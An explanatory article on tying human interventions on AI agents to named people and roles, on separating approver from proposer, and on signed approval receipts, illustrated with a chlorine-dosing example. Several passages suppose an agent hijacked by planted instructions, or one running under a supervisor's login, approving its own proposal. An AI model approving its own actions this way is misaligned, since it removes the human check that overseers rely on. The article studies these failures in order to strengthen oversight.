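# Attributing human interventions on AI systems to named people, and keeping the approver separate from the proposer

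## What it means to attribute an intervention to a person

Attribution, in the oversight of artificial intelligence, means establishing with evidence which person changed what an AI system did, and in what role that person acted. The act itself is an *intervention*: somebody approves an action the system has proposed, rejects it, overrides it, stops the system or starts it again. The subject has grown with the spread of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal by taking actions such as sending email, moving money or changing the settings of a machine, with limited human supervision. Organisations often require a person's consent before an agent takes its riskier actions, yet the log of that consent may contain only the name of an account or of a running process. (Researchers also use "attribution" for tracing an agent's action back to the messages and documents that fed into it. That is the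 sense in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), whose method does not assign responsibility to individuals.)

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A *principal* is a person, organisation, program or AI agent that a computer system can identify and grant rights to. The *proposer* is the principal that puts an action forward, often an AI agent, together with anyone who directed it to do so. The *approver* is the person whose consent the system requires before carrying out the action. *Separation of duties* is the rule that no single principal may carry out every step of a sensitive operation, so an organisation may want its approver and proposer to be different parties.

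### One line in a log

Suppose that at 03:14 an AI system at a water utility proposes cutting the chlorine dose from 1.2 to 0.8 milligrams per litre, and the dosing equipment makes the change. The log's only line about the decision is "approved: control-room-2". Some days later, an investigator wants to know how the plant came to cut its disinfectant by a third.

The line does not identify a person. "Control-room-2" could be a workstation, a login that the whole night shift uses, or a program. It is also possible that nobody approved the dose change. Approval software has to do something when no reviewer answers. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services for companies that build agents, recommends timeouts that pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default. If the plant's engineers had chosen approval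 as the safe default for a modest dose change, an expired timer could have produced the same line as a person approving it.

Even if a person did press the button, the investigator doesn't know that person's role. It might have been the shift supervisor, a trainee or a visiting contractor. The plant's rules might let any operator approve a change of 0.1 mg/L but reserve a change of 0.4 mg/L for the supervisor, so without the role the investigator can't check whether the person had the authority to approve the change. Nobody can tell what was on the screen, either. It may have shown both doses and the reason for the change, or only a button marked "continue". Tsipursky argues in an opinion piece, *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, that checking someone's identity and recording what that person saw and agreed to produce different records, and that an organisation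 that merges them may struggle to reconstruct an incident.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, formalizes this kind of ignorance. A rule for judging the claim "a person approved this change" from the records is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. If two possible histories of the night leave identical records, but the claim is true in only one, the rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule must return "undecidable". The supervisor's click and the expired timer are two such histories. Reading the log line more carefully cannot distinguish them, but a further record might, such as a sign-in log on a server that the control-room software cannot alter.

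### The chain from act to authority

Full attribution needs a chain of evidence that runs from the act to the authority behind it.

| Link | What would establish it in the chlorine example |
|---|---|
| Act | An entry for this approval, with its time and the exact change from 1.2 to 0.8 mg/L |
| Account | The login under which the approval arrived |
| Authenticated session | The sign-in that opened the session, with its time, workstation and credentials |
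| Person | Evidence that the owner of those credentials, and nobody else, was at the console |
| Role held at that moment | The duty roster as it stood at 03:14 |
| Authority attached to the role | The plant's rule on who may change a chlorine dose, and by how much |

Identification, authentication and authorisation are different parts of this chain, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Identification* distinguishes one party from the others. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an identifier as belonging to a single entity within a given context. *Authentication* checks that whoever is acting controls the credentials enrolled for that identity, such as a password or a hardware key. *Authorisation* is the decision to let the party do what it asks. In *Practical Principles for Computer Security*,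 Lampson (2006) described authentication as determining where a request came from, and authorisation as deciding whether to accept it.

Authentication proves that someone controls a set of credentials, which is less than the everyday meaning of the word suggests. In the 1970s, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined it as verifying the identity of a person or other outside agent making a request. NIST now defines it more cautiously, as a claimant proving "possession and control" of authenticators bound to an account in order to demonstrate that they are the person enrolled. Identifying the person from the credentials requires an inference that is usually good, but much of the difficulty of attribution lies in it.

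The same step sits inside the standard theory of roles. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, described a system with users $U$, roles $R$, permissions $P$ and sessions $S$, where a user is a human being. One relation, $UA \subseteq U \times R$, lists which users may take which roles. Another, $PA \subseteq P \times R$, lists which permissions go with which roles. The function $\text{user}(s)$ gives the single user to whom session $s$ belongs for as long as it lasts, and $\text{roles}(s)$ gives the roles that this user has switched on, all of which must come from the user's entries in $UA$. The session then carries the permissions

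$$\bigcup_{r \in \text{roles}(s)} \{\, p \mid (p, r) \in PA \,\}.$$

In an access-control system, somebody signs in, activates the role of shift supervisor and gains permission to approve a dose. An investigator works backwards from the approval to the session, then to the user, and then to the role and its permissions. This succeeds only if $\text{user}(s)$ returns one human being, which is true by definition in the model but in a control room depends on whether people use only their own sessions. Zhao's proofs rest on a similar assumption, that an approval which an independent server records for a signed-in account is the account holder's own. They are therefore strong on whether an approval covers an action, but they don't establish who pressed the button.

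### How the links break

A *shared account* is a login that several people use, so its log entries don't show which of them acted. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system" and used the term *protection group* for a principal that several individuals may use. Actions taken through such a principal can be attributed to the group, but not to any one member. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in its *Enforcement Alert* (2024) that some drinking-water systems its inspectors visited used a single login for all staff, but it did not give a count.

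People can share an account with software as well as with each other. In a teaching case that Zhao constructed, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's own log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The valid digital signatures on the agent's log don't show which of these happened.

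An individual login fails in a different way when its owner walks away without locking the screen. Suppose a supervisor signs in at 22:00 and leaves at 03:05 to look at a pump, and at 03:14 a colleague presses "approve" on the open screen. The log then attributes the approval to the supervisor, which is arguably worse than attributing it to nobody. The usual defences are a screen lock and *reauthentication*, which NIST defines as confirming that the person is still present and still intends to be signed in. CSF Tools' *AC-11*, a copy of the relevant control from NIST's security catalogue, requires the device to stay locked until the user signs in again. For operational technology, the computers that run physical plant, the moderate and high security baselines include this control, but the low baseline does not.

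The right person can trigger an intervention from the right console without having decided to make it. NIST describes an attack in which someone logged in to a bank clicks a malicious link in an email and unknowingly authorises a large transfer. The account, session and person are all genuine, but the person has not approved the transfer in any useful sense.

AI agents create another way for attribution to fail. In *delegation*, an agent acts for a person and the record names both, while in *impersonation*, the agent uses the person's credentials and the record names only the person. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log calls an agent makes on a user's behalf in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own actions. If the agent at the water plant ran under the supervisor's login, it could in principle approve its own proposal, and the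 log would show a human approval.

Tracing can also fail when every agent has its own valid identity. One agent passes a task to another, which passes part of it to a third, and no record connects the last action to the task a person authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. The paper suggests that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments. This overstates the result, because the 28% excludes organisations that can trace actions in most but not all of their environments.

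The list of roles may also be out of date. EPA inspectors also found water systems that had failed to curtail former employees' access. Someone who left in March could then approve a dose in June as a "shift supervisor", using credentials that still worked after their authority had ended. Short-notice swaps cause a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the roster lists one person as supervisor while another is doing the job. An investigator needs the list as it stood at 03:14, so a system that keeps only the current list has lost part of the evidence.

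The action an agent takes can also differ from the one a person approved. In a hypothetical example from Tsipursky, an employee approves an agent's purchase of machinery, and the agent then finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and shipping address. At the water plant, an operator might approve a cut to 1.0 mg/L and the agent might then apply 0.8 mg/L. *Action binding* guards against this by making an approval valid for only one exact action. The approver might also deny having given the approval. *Non-repudiation* means having evidence strong enough for a third party to reject such a denial, and digital signatures are a common way to support it.

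No settled design yet joins all of these links for AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, lists open questions for public comment, including how to bind an agent's identity to a human identity and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, now offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more on a rolling basis.

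### Names and roles

A name and a role serve different purposes, and a log with only one of them can look more complete than it is. Sandhu and colleagues define a role as a job function or title together with the authority and responsibility it confers. Roles change more slowly than the people who hold them, and some, such as shift manager, rotate among several people by design. An entry that reads "approved by the shift supervisor" will therefore still make sense in five years, when the staff have changed, and an auditor can compare it directly with the plant's rules.

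The investigator needs to ask the *role holder*, the person who held the position at the time, what the screen showed and why the dose cut seemed reasonable. A role alone does not identify that person. The name is also needed to check that the approver and the proposer were different people, because one person may hold two roles. An operator could direct the AI system to propose a lower dose and then approve it as acting supervisor, and a log that recorded only roles would show two parties.

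The better record has both, and security theory has long had a way to express this. *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, by Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, describes compound principals, which can represent a party acting in an adopted role or with authority delegated by another party.

Some governance schemes include a third kind of name, that of an owner. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that every AI identity have a designated human owner who is accountable for it "in substance, not merely form". An investigator would then know whom to call about the dosing system, but not who approved the change at 03:14, because the owner may not have been involved.

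### What people do, and why anyone asks

The five kinds of intervention leave different traces. An approval normally leaves both a log entry and an effect in the world, which an investigator can compare. A rejection leaves the dose unchanged, so if the log entry is lost, nothing in the plant shows that the rejection happened. That entry matters when an investigator is checking whether a reviewer ever rejects anything.

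An override replaces the system's action with the person's own. An operator who enters 1.0 mg/L instead of the suggested 0.8 is proposing a new action, and the plant's policy determines whether a second person must approve it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) states that "a human override still needs provenance", meaning a traceable origin. People can be tempted to skip this because they tend to treat the human correction as safe.

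Identity checks can be stricter for restarting a system than for stopping it. Anyone at a plant who sees danger needs to be able to stop the system at once. A demanding identity check before a stop could do harm, so it may be better to work out afterwards who pressed the button. Restarting is seldom as urgent, so there is time to establish who is judging that the cause of the stop has gone.

Some oversight involves no intervention. In the middle tier of the AWS guidance, an agent takes medium-risk actions with the operator's awareness but without waiting for consent. If the operator sees the notice and does nothing, there is no act to attribute, although investigators may well ask about the inaction.

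How much of the chain an organisation needs depends on why it keeps the record. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes that systems record human approvals, overrides and corrections for auditing, operational review, incident analysis and improving the agent. For audits, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. An auditor checking a month of dose changes against the rules can do much of the work with roles, times and proof that the proposer and approver were different people. An incident investigator needs the person's name and a record of what was on the screen.

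Analysts may not need reviewers' names to learn from past decisions. To find out whether one reviewer approves everything after midnight, an analyst only needs to know that the same person made those approvals. A meaningless but unique label, which NIST calls a pseudonymous identifier, is enough.

Legal liability requires the strongest evidence, since the person has a reason to dispute the record. According to Zhao, even complete records cannot establish what the approver understood or who bears legal responsibility. A court may infer the first and decide the second, but it will rely on the law and testimony as well as the log.

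### Three questions for the evidence

Arguments for putting names on interventions tend to run together three claims that need separate evidence.

A record is true if the person named in the log performed the act, in the role and with the authority the log gives. Security analysis, tests of real systems and reconstructions of past failures can all help establish whether a record is true. A true record may still describe a careless decision.

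Naming people may or may not improve their decisions. An operator who knows that her name will be in the log might study the chlorine proposal more closely. She might also reject sound proposals to protect herself, or work just as she did before. We can find out only by comparing people's decisions with and without identification, not through cryptography.

An approver who is independent of the proposer may catch a mistake, or may trust that the proposer has already checked. Requiring two people can stop a lone wrongdoer even if the second person is no better at spotting errors. Evidence that the rule prevents fraud therefore doesn't show that anyone would notice a mistake, such as a dose entered as 0.8 instead of 1.2.

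## Security theory: why the proposer should not approve

Banks and armed forces required two people for sensitive acts, under the two-man rule, long before anyone built the requirement into software. In computer security it goes back to the 1970s, when Saltzer and Schroeder made "separation of privilege" one of their eight design principles. They credited Roger Needham with the observation that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. In their glossary, they call an approval step a *prescript*, a rule that people must follow before they gain access, which makes room for human judgment and so discourages abuse.

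### What the rule requires

David Clark and David Wilson brought separation of duties into business computing with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Their model lets users change important data only through certified procedures. The system must authenticate everyone who tries to run one, and whoever assigns procedures to users must keep incompatible duties apart. Each procedure must also write enough detail to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation later. The separation depends on authentication to distinguish people rather than just accounts, and on the log to let someone check afterwards that duties were kept apart.

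Clark and Wilson wanted different people to carry out the parts of an operation, partly to prevent fraud and partly because a computer generally can't check whether its records match the world. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, retell their example of a purchase. One person orders the goods, another compares the invoice with the order, a third checks that the goods arrived, and a fourth authorises payment. If the goods don't exist, the person checking the delivery will find nothing there. At the water plant, a colleague can add this kind of check by taking a sample and measuring the chlorine, but not by rereading the agent's figures.

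The rule itself is short. For an action $a$, let $P(a)$ be the accounts that proposed it, including those of anyone who directed the agent to do so, and let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the accounts that approved it. Write $h(x)$ for whoever is really in control of account $x$. Then

$$h(c_i) \notin \{h(p) : p \in P(a)\} \ \text{for every } i, \qquad h(c_i) \neq h(c_j) \ \text{whenever } i \neq j.$$

In words, no approver is a proposer, and the approvers are all different people. (Whether someone who merely launched the agent belongs in $P(a)$ is a question about delegation.)

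Keeping the approver separate from the proposer takes more than requiring a minimum number of people. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) describes a separation-of-duty policy as requiring a team of at least $k$ users for a sensitive task. Suppose the plant wants two approvals for a large dose change and sets $k = 2$. An operator could direct the agent to propose the change, approve it herself and get the second approval from a colleague. This would satisfy the policy even though she approved her own proposal.

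*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for collections of documents that AI agents consult, includes a current version of the rule. Agents can read only published documents, and under Proposition 2, the principal who publishes a draft version must not be its author, even if the author is also a reviewer. The software enforces this at the interface through which programs change a document's status, so a misbehaving client can't skip it.

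Despite its name, the proposition is a design requirement, and it applies only in "governed" mode. The default is "ungoverned", in which a new document becomes available to agents as soon as its author creates it. An organisation can switch to governed mode later, but the history keeps the earlier automatic approvals, so an auditor needs to know the date of the switch. The proposition's wording also seems to let people approve text that is almost entirely their own. If Ana writes a policy, Ben fixes a comma and the system records Ben as the author of the new version, the proposition doesn't stop Ana from approving it.

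### Separating roles, or separating acts

An organisation can separate duties when it assigns roles or when people act. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, collected the existing variants and added the history-based one.

| Form of separation | What it forbids | Effect at the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Static | One person ever holding both roles | Anyone who may propose doses may never approve any |
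| Simple dynamic | One person using both roles at the same time | A supervisor must leave one role before taking up the other |
| Object-based | One person acting twice on the same object | Whoever proposed a change can't act on that change again |
| Operational | Roles with shared members that together cover every step of a task | Nobody's roles add up to the whole job of changing a dose |
| History-based | One person doing every step of a task on the same object | A supervisor may propose one change and approve another |

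Simon and Zurko considered static separation too rigid for real organisations, where people often have good reasons to hold both roles. Nash and Poland had already described a widely used device for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. According to Simon and Zurko, the device used two groups of authorising officers with no members in common. Each day one or two people from each group served as officers, and every transaction needed approval from both groups.

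Li and colleagues argue that simple dynamic separation doesn't separate duties at all, because a user can do half the task in one role, sign out, and finish it in a new session under the other role. Static separation can also fail if roles change while work is in progress. In their example, Bob places an order, loses the permission to order, and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. A plant could make the same mistake at a shift change by promoting an operator who has a proposal pending to acting supervisor.

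History-based separation fits approvals best, provided the plant defines the task as only proposing and approving a dose. If the task also includes applying the dose, the general definition allows one person to both propose and approve it, as long as somebody else applies it.

Checking in advance whether a system keeps duties separate can be hard. Li and colleagues call a system safe for a task with $n$ permissions if no group of $k-1$ users holds all $n$ between them. They proved that deciding this is coNP-complete. Confirming that a given group holds all $n$ permissions is quick, but every known method of proving that no such group exists can take exponential time in the worst case. When $k = 2$ the problem is easy, because each user can be checked individually.

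Administrators usually work with constraints such as "nobody may be both engineer and finance officer", and software can quickly check whether everyone's current roles obey them. But checking that the constraints guarantee the policy is coNP-complete, even when each constraint bars a single pair of roles and the policy requires only two people. If one role already carries every permission, no such constraint helps. Li and colleagues note that the problem translates into a standard logic problem that practical solvers handle well. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied next-generation access control, a newer model in which rights depend on attributes, and found that deciding whether a system is safe is also coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their improved algorithm ran close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

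The check is much easier if the system waits until somebody presses "approve", because it then needs only a handful of comparisons between that person and the recorded proposers and any earlier approvers. Simon and Zurko describe the required history as a table showing which principal performed which action on which target. That table is a record of attribution, so separation can be no more reliable than the attribution it depends on. If the whole night shift shares the account "control-room-2", the software must either refuse every approval from the shift or let people approve their own proposals.

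### Dishonesty and honest error

An approver protects against dishonesty if she would refuse to join in, and against error if she would notice what the proposer missed. An approver may have only one of these qualities. Two operators who trained together and read the same screen may be incorruptible and still overlook the same wrong digit. The proposer's brother-in-law from another plant might spot the digit at once, but he would also be easy to recruit as an accomplice.

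To guard against dishonesty, the approver needs separate credentials, no share in the proposer's gain and preferably a different boss. To guard against error, the approver needs separate information, such as a reading from another probe or a dose calculated a different way. The formal rule that proposers may not approve their own interventions does not guarantee any of these conditions.

It also matters who picks the approver. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs an operation, so that conspirators can't count on being paired. Suppose that 1% of staff would approve a fraud and that 20 people are eligible to approve. A randomly chosen approver has a 1% chance of being willing. A proposer who can choose the approver, and who knows his colleagues well, succeeds if at least one of the 20 is willing, which has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

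For honest error the arithmetic depends on how often two reviewers miss the same thing. Let each of them miss a share $m$ of errors, and let $r$ be the correlation between their misses. The covariance of two yes-or-no events with equal probability $m$ is $r\,m(1-m)$, and it is also the probability that both happen minus $m^2$. So

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + r\,m(1-m).$$

| Each reviewer misses | Correlation | Both miss |
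|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| 35% | 0 | 12% |
| 35% | 0.5 | 24% |

In this example, a careful reviewer working alone misses 20%. Adding a second, independent reviewer reduces that to 4%, but a correlation of 0.5 halves the improvement. The rows with 35% describe reviewers who relax because each trusts the other to check. Such a pair still misses less than one careful reviewer if the two are independent, but misses more once the correlation exceeds about 0.34. How much real reviewers relax is an empirical question.

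Reviewers' misses stay correlated even when the reviewers never talk to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and nobody misses them, while each reviewer misses 40% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20% overall. Both miss the same error 8% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. A faulty chlorine probe that feeds both reviewers' screens would raise the correlation further.

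Adding a second reviewer also blocks more good proposals. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of good proposals, and either can stop a change, together they block almost 10%.

### When an agent can approve its own proposal

Giving an agent access to the approval step removes both protections. An attacker might take over the agent by planting instructions in a document it reads. Normally the attacker would still have to get a harmful dose past a person, but if the agent can also approve, no one else is needed. If the agent is mistaken, the same wrong belief about the water can produce both the proposal and the approval. The correlation is then 1 and the formula reduces to $m$, so the approval step catches no errors.

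Simon and Zurko described an older form of this problem. If an authorising officer unknowingly ran a *trojan horse*, a malicious program disguised as a useful one, it could submit both approvals that a transaction needed. They proposed that the system ask the user to confirm the use of a powerful role, through a channel that other programs can't imitate. An administrator could require this for every action or only for the first. When an agent shares a supervisor's session, it is safer to require confirmation of every approval, because a single confirmation at 22:00 could otherwise cover whatever the agent approves at 03:14.

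Removing an agent's "approve" permission isn't enough if the agent can still edit the list of approvers or create accounts. Clark and Wilson barred whoever certifies a procedure from running it. But, as Simon and Zurko point out, their formal model didn't record who the certifier was, so administrators had to remember and enforce the rule themselves. For agents, the software should enforce this rule.

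If another agent is the approver, the proposer and approver are two principals with different names. But if both agents run on the same model and read the same data, they may well make the same mistakes, and an instruction planted to manipulate one could also work on the other.

### Collusion, double identities and coercion

Separating the approver from the proposer means that fraud takes two dishonest people instead of one. It doesn't prevent two people from colluding, and adding approvers only makes the conspiracy larger and riskier. If two people collude in a theft, the log may still accurately record that two real, authorised people approved it.

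One person with two identities can defeat the rule without an accomplice, because the software checks that $c_1 \neq c_2$ when the formal rule requires $h(c_1) \neq h(c_2)$. Simon and Zurko's system could group all of a user's principals under one "actor", but they conceded that it could not guarantee the grouping was complete, so administrators had to establish that by other means. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft protocol that forbids an action's initiator from approving it, relies on whoever runs the directory of approvers to vouch for which person each identifier belongs to. ContextNest typically identifies people by email address, so someone with two enrolled addresses could write a document under one and publish it under the other.

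Coercion leaves even less trace. If a manager directs the agent to cut the dose and tells a trainee to approve it, the log shows two different people in the right order. A free approval would have produced the same entries, so by Zhao's reasoning no sound rule could distinguish a coerced approval from a free one using that log. It helps if the approver doesn't report to the proposer and can refuse without giving a reason, but an organisation has to arrange this outside the software.

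### Small teams, delay and emergencies

If a proposal requires $k$ approvals and the person behind it cannot approve it, a plant needs at least $k+1$ qualified people within reach. Suppose three people are qualified, one of them is directing the agent, and each of the other two independently answers the phone on 80% of nights. The plant can get at least one approval on 96% of nights but two on only 64%.

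Small organisations therefore relax the rule. The documentation for the device that Nash and Poland studied suggested that small companies could let the manager who picks the officers serve as one of them. Simon and Zurko warned that burdensome controls lead people to find ways around them. It is better to record an exception openly than to have a supervisor lend a colleague her password so that work can continue, because sharing the password undermines both separation and attribution, and the log will not show that it happened.

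Systems that require a second approver usually let one person act alone in an emergency and have somebody else review the act afterwards, which is often called "breaking the glass". Saltzer and Schroeder discussed the reasoning behind this as *compromise recording*, the idea that a reliable record that something went wrong can sometimes replace a mechanism that prevents it. For example, a general who knows that the enemy has seen his plan can make a new one. They doubted how well this would work in computers, because a clever attacker can erase the evidence.

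A bad configuration change can be reversed after review, but not a payment that has left the country or water that people have drunk. Where later review is acceptable, anyone who uses break-glass (emergency) access should have to log in individually and state a reason. The permission should expire quickly, and the log should be stored where that person can't alter it. Someone else must review the action, or people could use emergency access to avoid separate approval. An agent should not be able to declare the emergency, since it would then be approving its own action. Plants should also count how often break-glass access is used, because nightly use points to a staffing problem or an approval rule that doesn't fit the work.

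### One person to stop, two to restart

A common proposal lets any one qualified person stop an AI system but requires two to restart it. The miss formula supports this. Suppose the system has become dangerous, and each of two operators independently has a 20% chance of failing to see it. If either operator may stop the system, it keeps running only when both miss the danger, which happens 4% of the time. If both must agree to stop it, one miss is enough to keep it running, which happens 36% of the time. A lone operator would wrongly restart a system that is still dangerous 20% of the time, while two who must agree would do so 4% of the time. Both parts of the proposal follow the same rule, that the system runs only while no qualified person objects.

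Letting either operator stop the system alone causes more needless stops. If each operator would wrongly stop a healthy system 5% of the time, the plant gets a needless stop in nearly 10% of cases when either may act, against 0.25% when both must agree. Suppose the system is dangerous on one occasion in a hundred. With these figures, letting one person stop it is better if a missed danger does more than about 30 times as much harm as a needless stop. That seems likely for a system that doses drinking water, and much less likely for one that sorts invoices.

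All of this assumes that the stopped state is safe. Cutting off the chlorine pump would send untreated water to customers, so "stop" at the plant has to mean taking control from the AI system and either holding the last safe dose or dosing by hand. The number of people an action requires should depend on whether it leads to a dangerous state. Switching off an AI system that watches for intruders or gas leaks, for example, removes a protection, so stopping it should require two people and restarting it only one.

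An easy stop also makes it easy for a disgruntled employee or an intruder to cause an outage. Saltzer and Schroeder counted unauthorised denial of use as a form of sabotage, alongside unauthorised changes to data. Requiring a second person for every stop would have serious drawbacks, given the 36% above. It is better to let the stop go through, investigate it later, and limit the damage by having people ready to run the plant by hand.

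The rule for restarts is hardest to follow at night, when the supervisor may be the only qualified person on site and has good reason to want the system running again. If the plant can run safely by hand until morning, the emergency exception shouldn't cover a restart.

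## Protocol designs: how an approval is tied to a person

Rules that separate the approver from the proposer are only as reliable as the record of who acted. Several designs published in 2026 strengthen that record by having the approver's own device sign each decision. The designs use old cryptography and differ in what the approver signs, who vouches for the approver's key, and which machine checks the signature before the action goes ahead.

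### A dose change, step by step

Suppose the water plant wants its night supervisor, Ruth Adler, to approve large changes to the chlorine dose. Somebody first has to check that she is Ruth Adler. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, grade this check by identity assurance level (IAL) and later sign-ins by authentication assurance level (AAL).

| Level | Identity check (IAL) | Sign-in (AAL) |
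|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person's core details match credible records | One factor is enough, such as a password |
| 2 | Stronger evidence, and a firmer check that it belongs to the applicant | Two different factors |
| 3 | A trained agent deals with the applicant directly at an on-site session and takes a biometric sample | Two factors, including a phishing-resistant key that can't leave its device |

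A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on the other. If the plant handed out AAL3 keys without checking anyone's identity documents, its records would reliably show that the same person approved every dose in June, but not who that person was. As Tsipursky notes, the guidelines also don't create a protocol for approving an agent's actions, so the plant still needs a record of each transaction.

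After the identity check, Ruth's phone creates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays on the phone, and a public key, which goes to the plant. The phone can use the private key to compute a *digital signature* for any message. Anyone who has the public key can check that signature but can't feasibly forge one. Some audit logs protect their entries with a shared secret instead, so anyone who can check an entry can also fabricate one. An outside investigator would then have to trust that the plant hadn't fabricated any entries.

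An administrator adds Ruth's public key to an *approver directory*, with her identifier, her role as shift supervisor, and the entry's start and end dates. In Schrock's design, replacing a key closes the old entry and adds a new one. If the plant handles role changes the same way, an investigator can later look up the entry that was valid at 03:14.

At 03:12 the AI system proposes cutting the dose from 1.2 to 0.8 milligrams per litre. The approval software writes the proposal in a fixed form, perhaps like this:

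```
{"action": "set_chlorine_dose",
 "from_micrograms_per_litre": 1200,
 "proposer": "dosing-agent-2",
 "target": "pump-4",
 "to_micrograms_per_litre": 800}
```

The form has to be fixed because the next step is to compute a *hash* of the text, which depends on every character. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string that identifies it. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts that share one. Changing 800 to 801, or adding a space, gives an unrelated hash. Two programs that used different spacing or field order would therefore treat one dose change as two different actions.

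Schrock and *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) both avoid this by using the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard for writing data. Schrock also requires software to reject numbers with a fractional part, because programming languages don't always write them identically, so the example counts in micrograms.

Ruth's phone now has to show her the proposal. The software should build the screen from the data it hashed, never from a description the agent wrote. Otherwise she might read "minor dose correction" while signing a cut to 0.2 mg/L. Schrock lets an agent attach a reason of up to 280 characters, but the phone must label it as the agent's unverified claim.

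When she presses "approve", the phone asks for her PIN or fingerprint. All three of the 2026 designs discussed here can use *WebAuthn*, the web standard behind passkeys. In an ordinary WebAuthn sign-in, a website sends the phone a random *challenge*. The phone checks the PIN or fingerprint and then signs data that covers the challenge, the website's address and a flag meaning "user verified". For an approval, the software sends a hash of the approval's terms as the challenge. If $a$ is the action in its fixed form and $H$ is the hash function, the challenge is roughly

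$$c = H\big(H(a),\ \text{policy},\ \text{approver},\ n,\ t_{\text{start}},\ t_{\text{end}}\big).$$

Here $n$ is a *nonce*, a random value that the software never issues twice, and the two times limit how long the approval lasts. The policy term is a hash of the plant's current rules, so a signature given under old rules isn't valid under new ones. The designs achieve action binding because the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the dose, the pump or the deadline.

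The plant receives the flag, not the fingerprint, and the flag means only that somebody passed the phone's check. If Ruth's husband has stored a fingerprint on the same phone, or knows her PIN, his approval looks the same as hers. Phones also often copy passkeys to their owner's other devices through a cloud account. NIST accepts such passkeys at AAL2 but not at AAL3.

Just before changing the dose, the controller should check the signature, mark the approval as used and refuse any later attempt to use it. This protects the plant only if every controller consults the same list of used approvals, because two controllers with separate lists could each accept the same approval once.

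*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, adds another check at this point: whether the facts the approver saw are still true. In its sample code, an approval lasts 15 minutes, and the program stops if those facts have changed. Suppose Ruth approves lowering the dose from 1.2, but a colleague has already lowered it to 1.0 when her approval arrives. The controller should stop and wait for a new proposal.

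The last step is to log the approval where nobody can alter it undetected. Schrock's log is a *Merkle tree*, which combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one root hash remains. The log's operator signs the root. Schrock's example log has 90,210 entries, and proving that an approval is present takes at most 17 hashes, because $2^{17}$ exceeds 90,210. An auditor can check them offline. The check shows that Ruth's key was valid when she signed, but not whether the plant has revoked it since.

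A signature doesn't prove when it was made, so someone who steals Ruth's key in August can sign an approval dated March. Where timing matters, Schrock requires independent evidence of the order of events, such as a signed root that an outsider received before the theft. *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a way to keep old receipts verifiable, because an organisation may have to retain them for five or six years and attackers may learn to break the algorithms before then.

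### Schrock's authorization receipts

Two of the designs, Schrock's authorization receipts and the protocol that Kumaresan (2026) describes in *counter-sign*, are Internet-Drafts. These are working documents that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises much of the internet's technology. Each draft has a single author, who is from the company behind the protocol (EMILIA Protocol for Schrock and Countersign Labs for Kumaresan). The IETF has endorsed neither draft, and in August 2026 its status page listed Schrock's as an individual document with no responsible area director.

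Schrock sorts approvals by who controls the signing key.

| Key class | Who holds the approver's key | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | The approver, on a phone or security key that demands a PIN or biometric | An enrolled device signed after verifying its user |
| B | The approver, in software on a computer or phone | An enrolled key signed, with less protection for the key |
| C | The company that runs the approval service | The company claims that the person approved |

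The draft includes class C only to describe older systems, and Schrock advises against it for new ones. In a class C system, Ruth logs in and clicks, and the service signs on her behalf. A valid signature doesn't prove that Ruth approved anything, because the service could have produced it without her.

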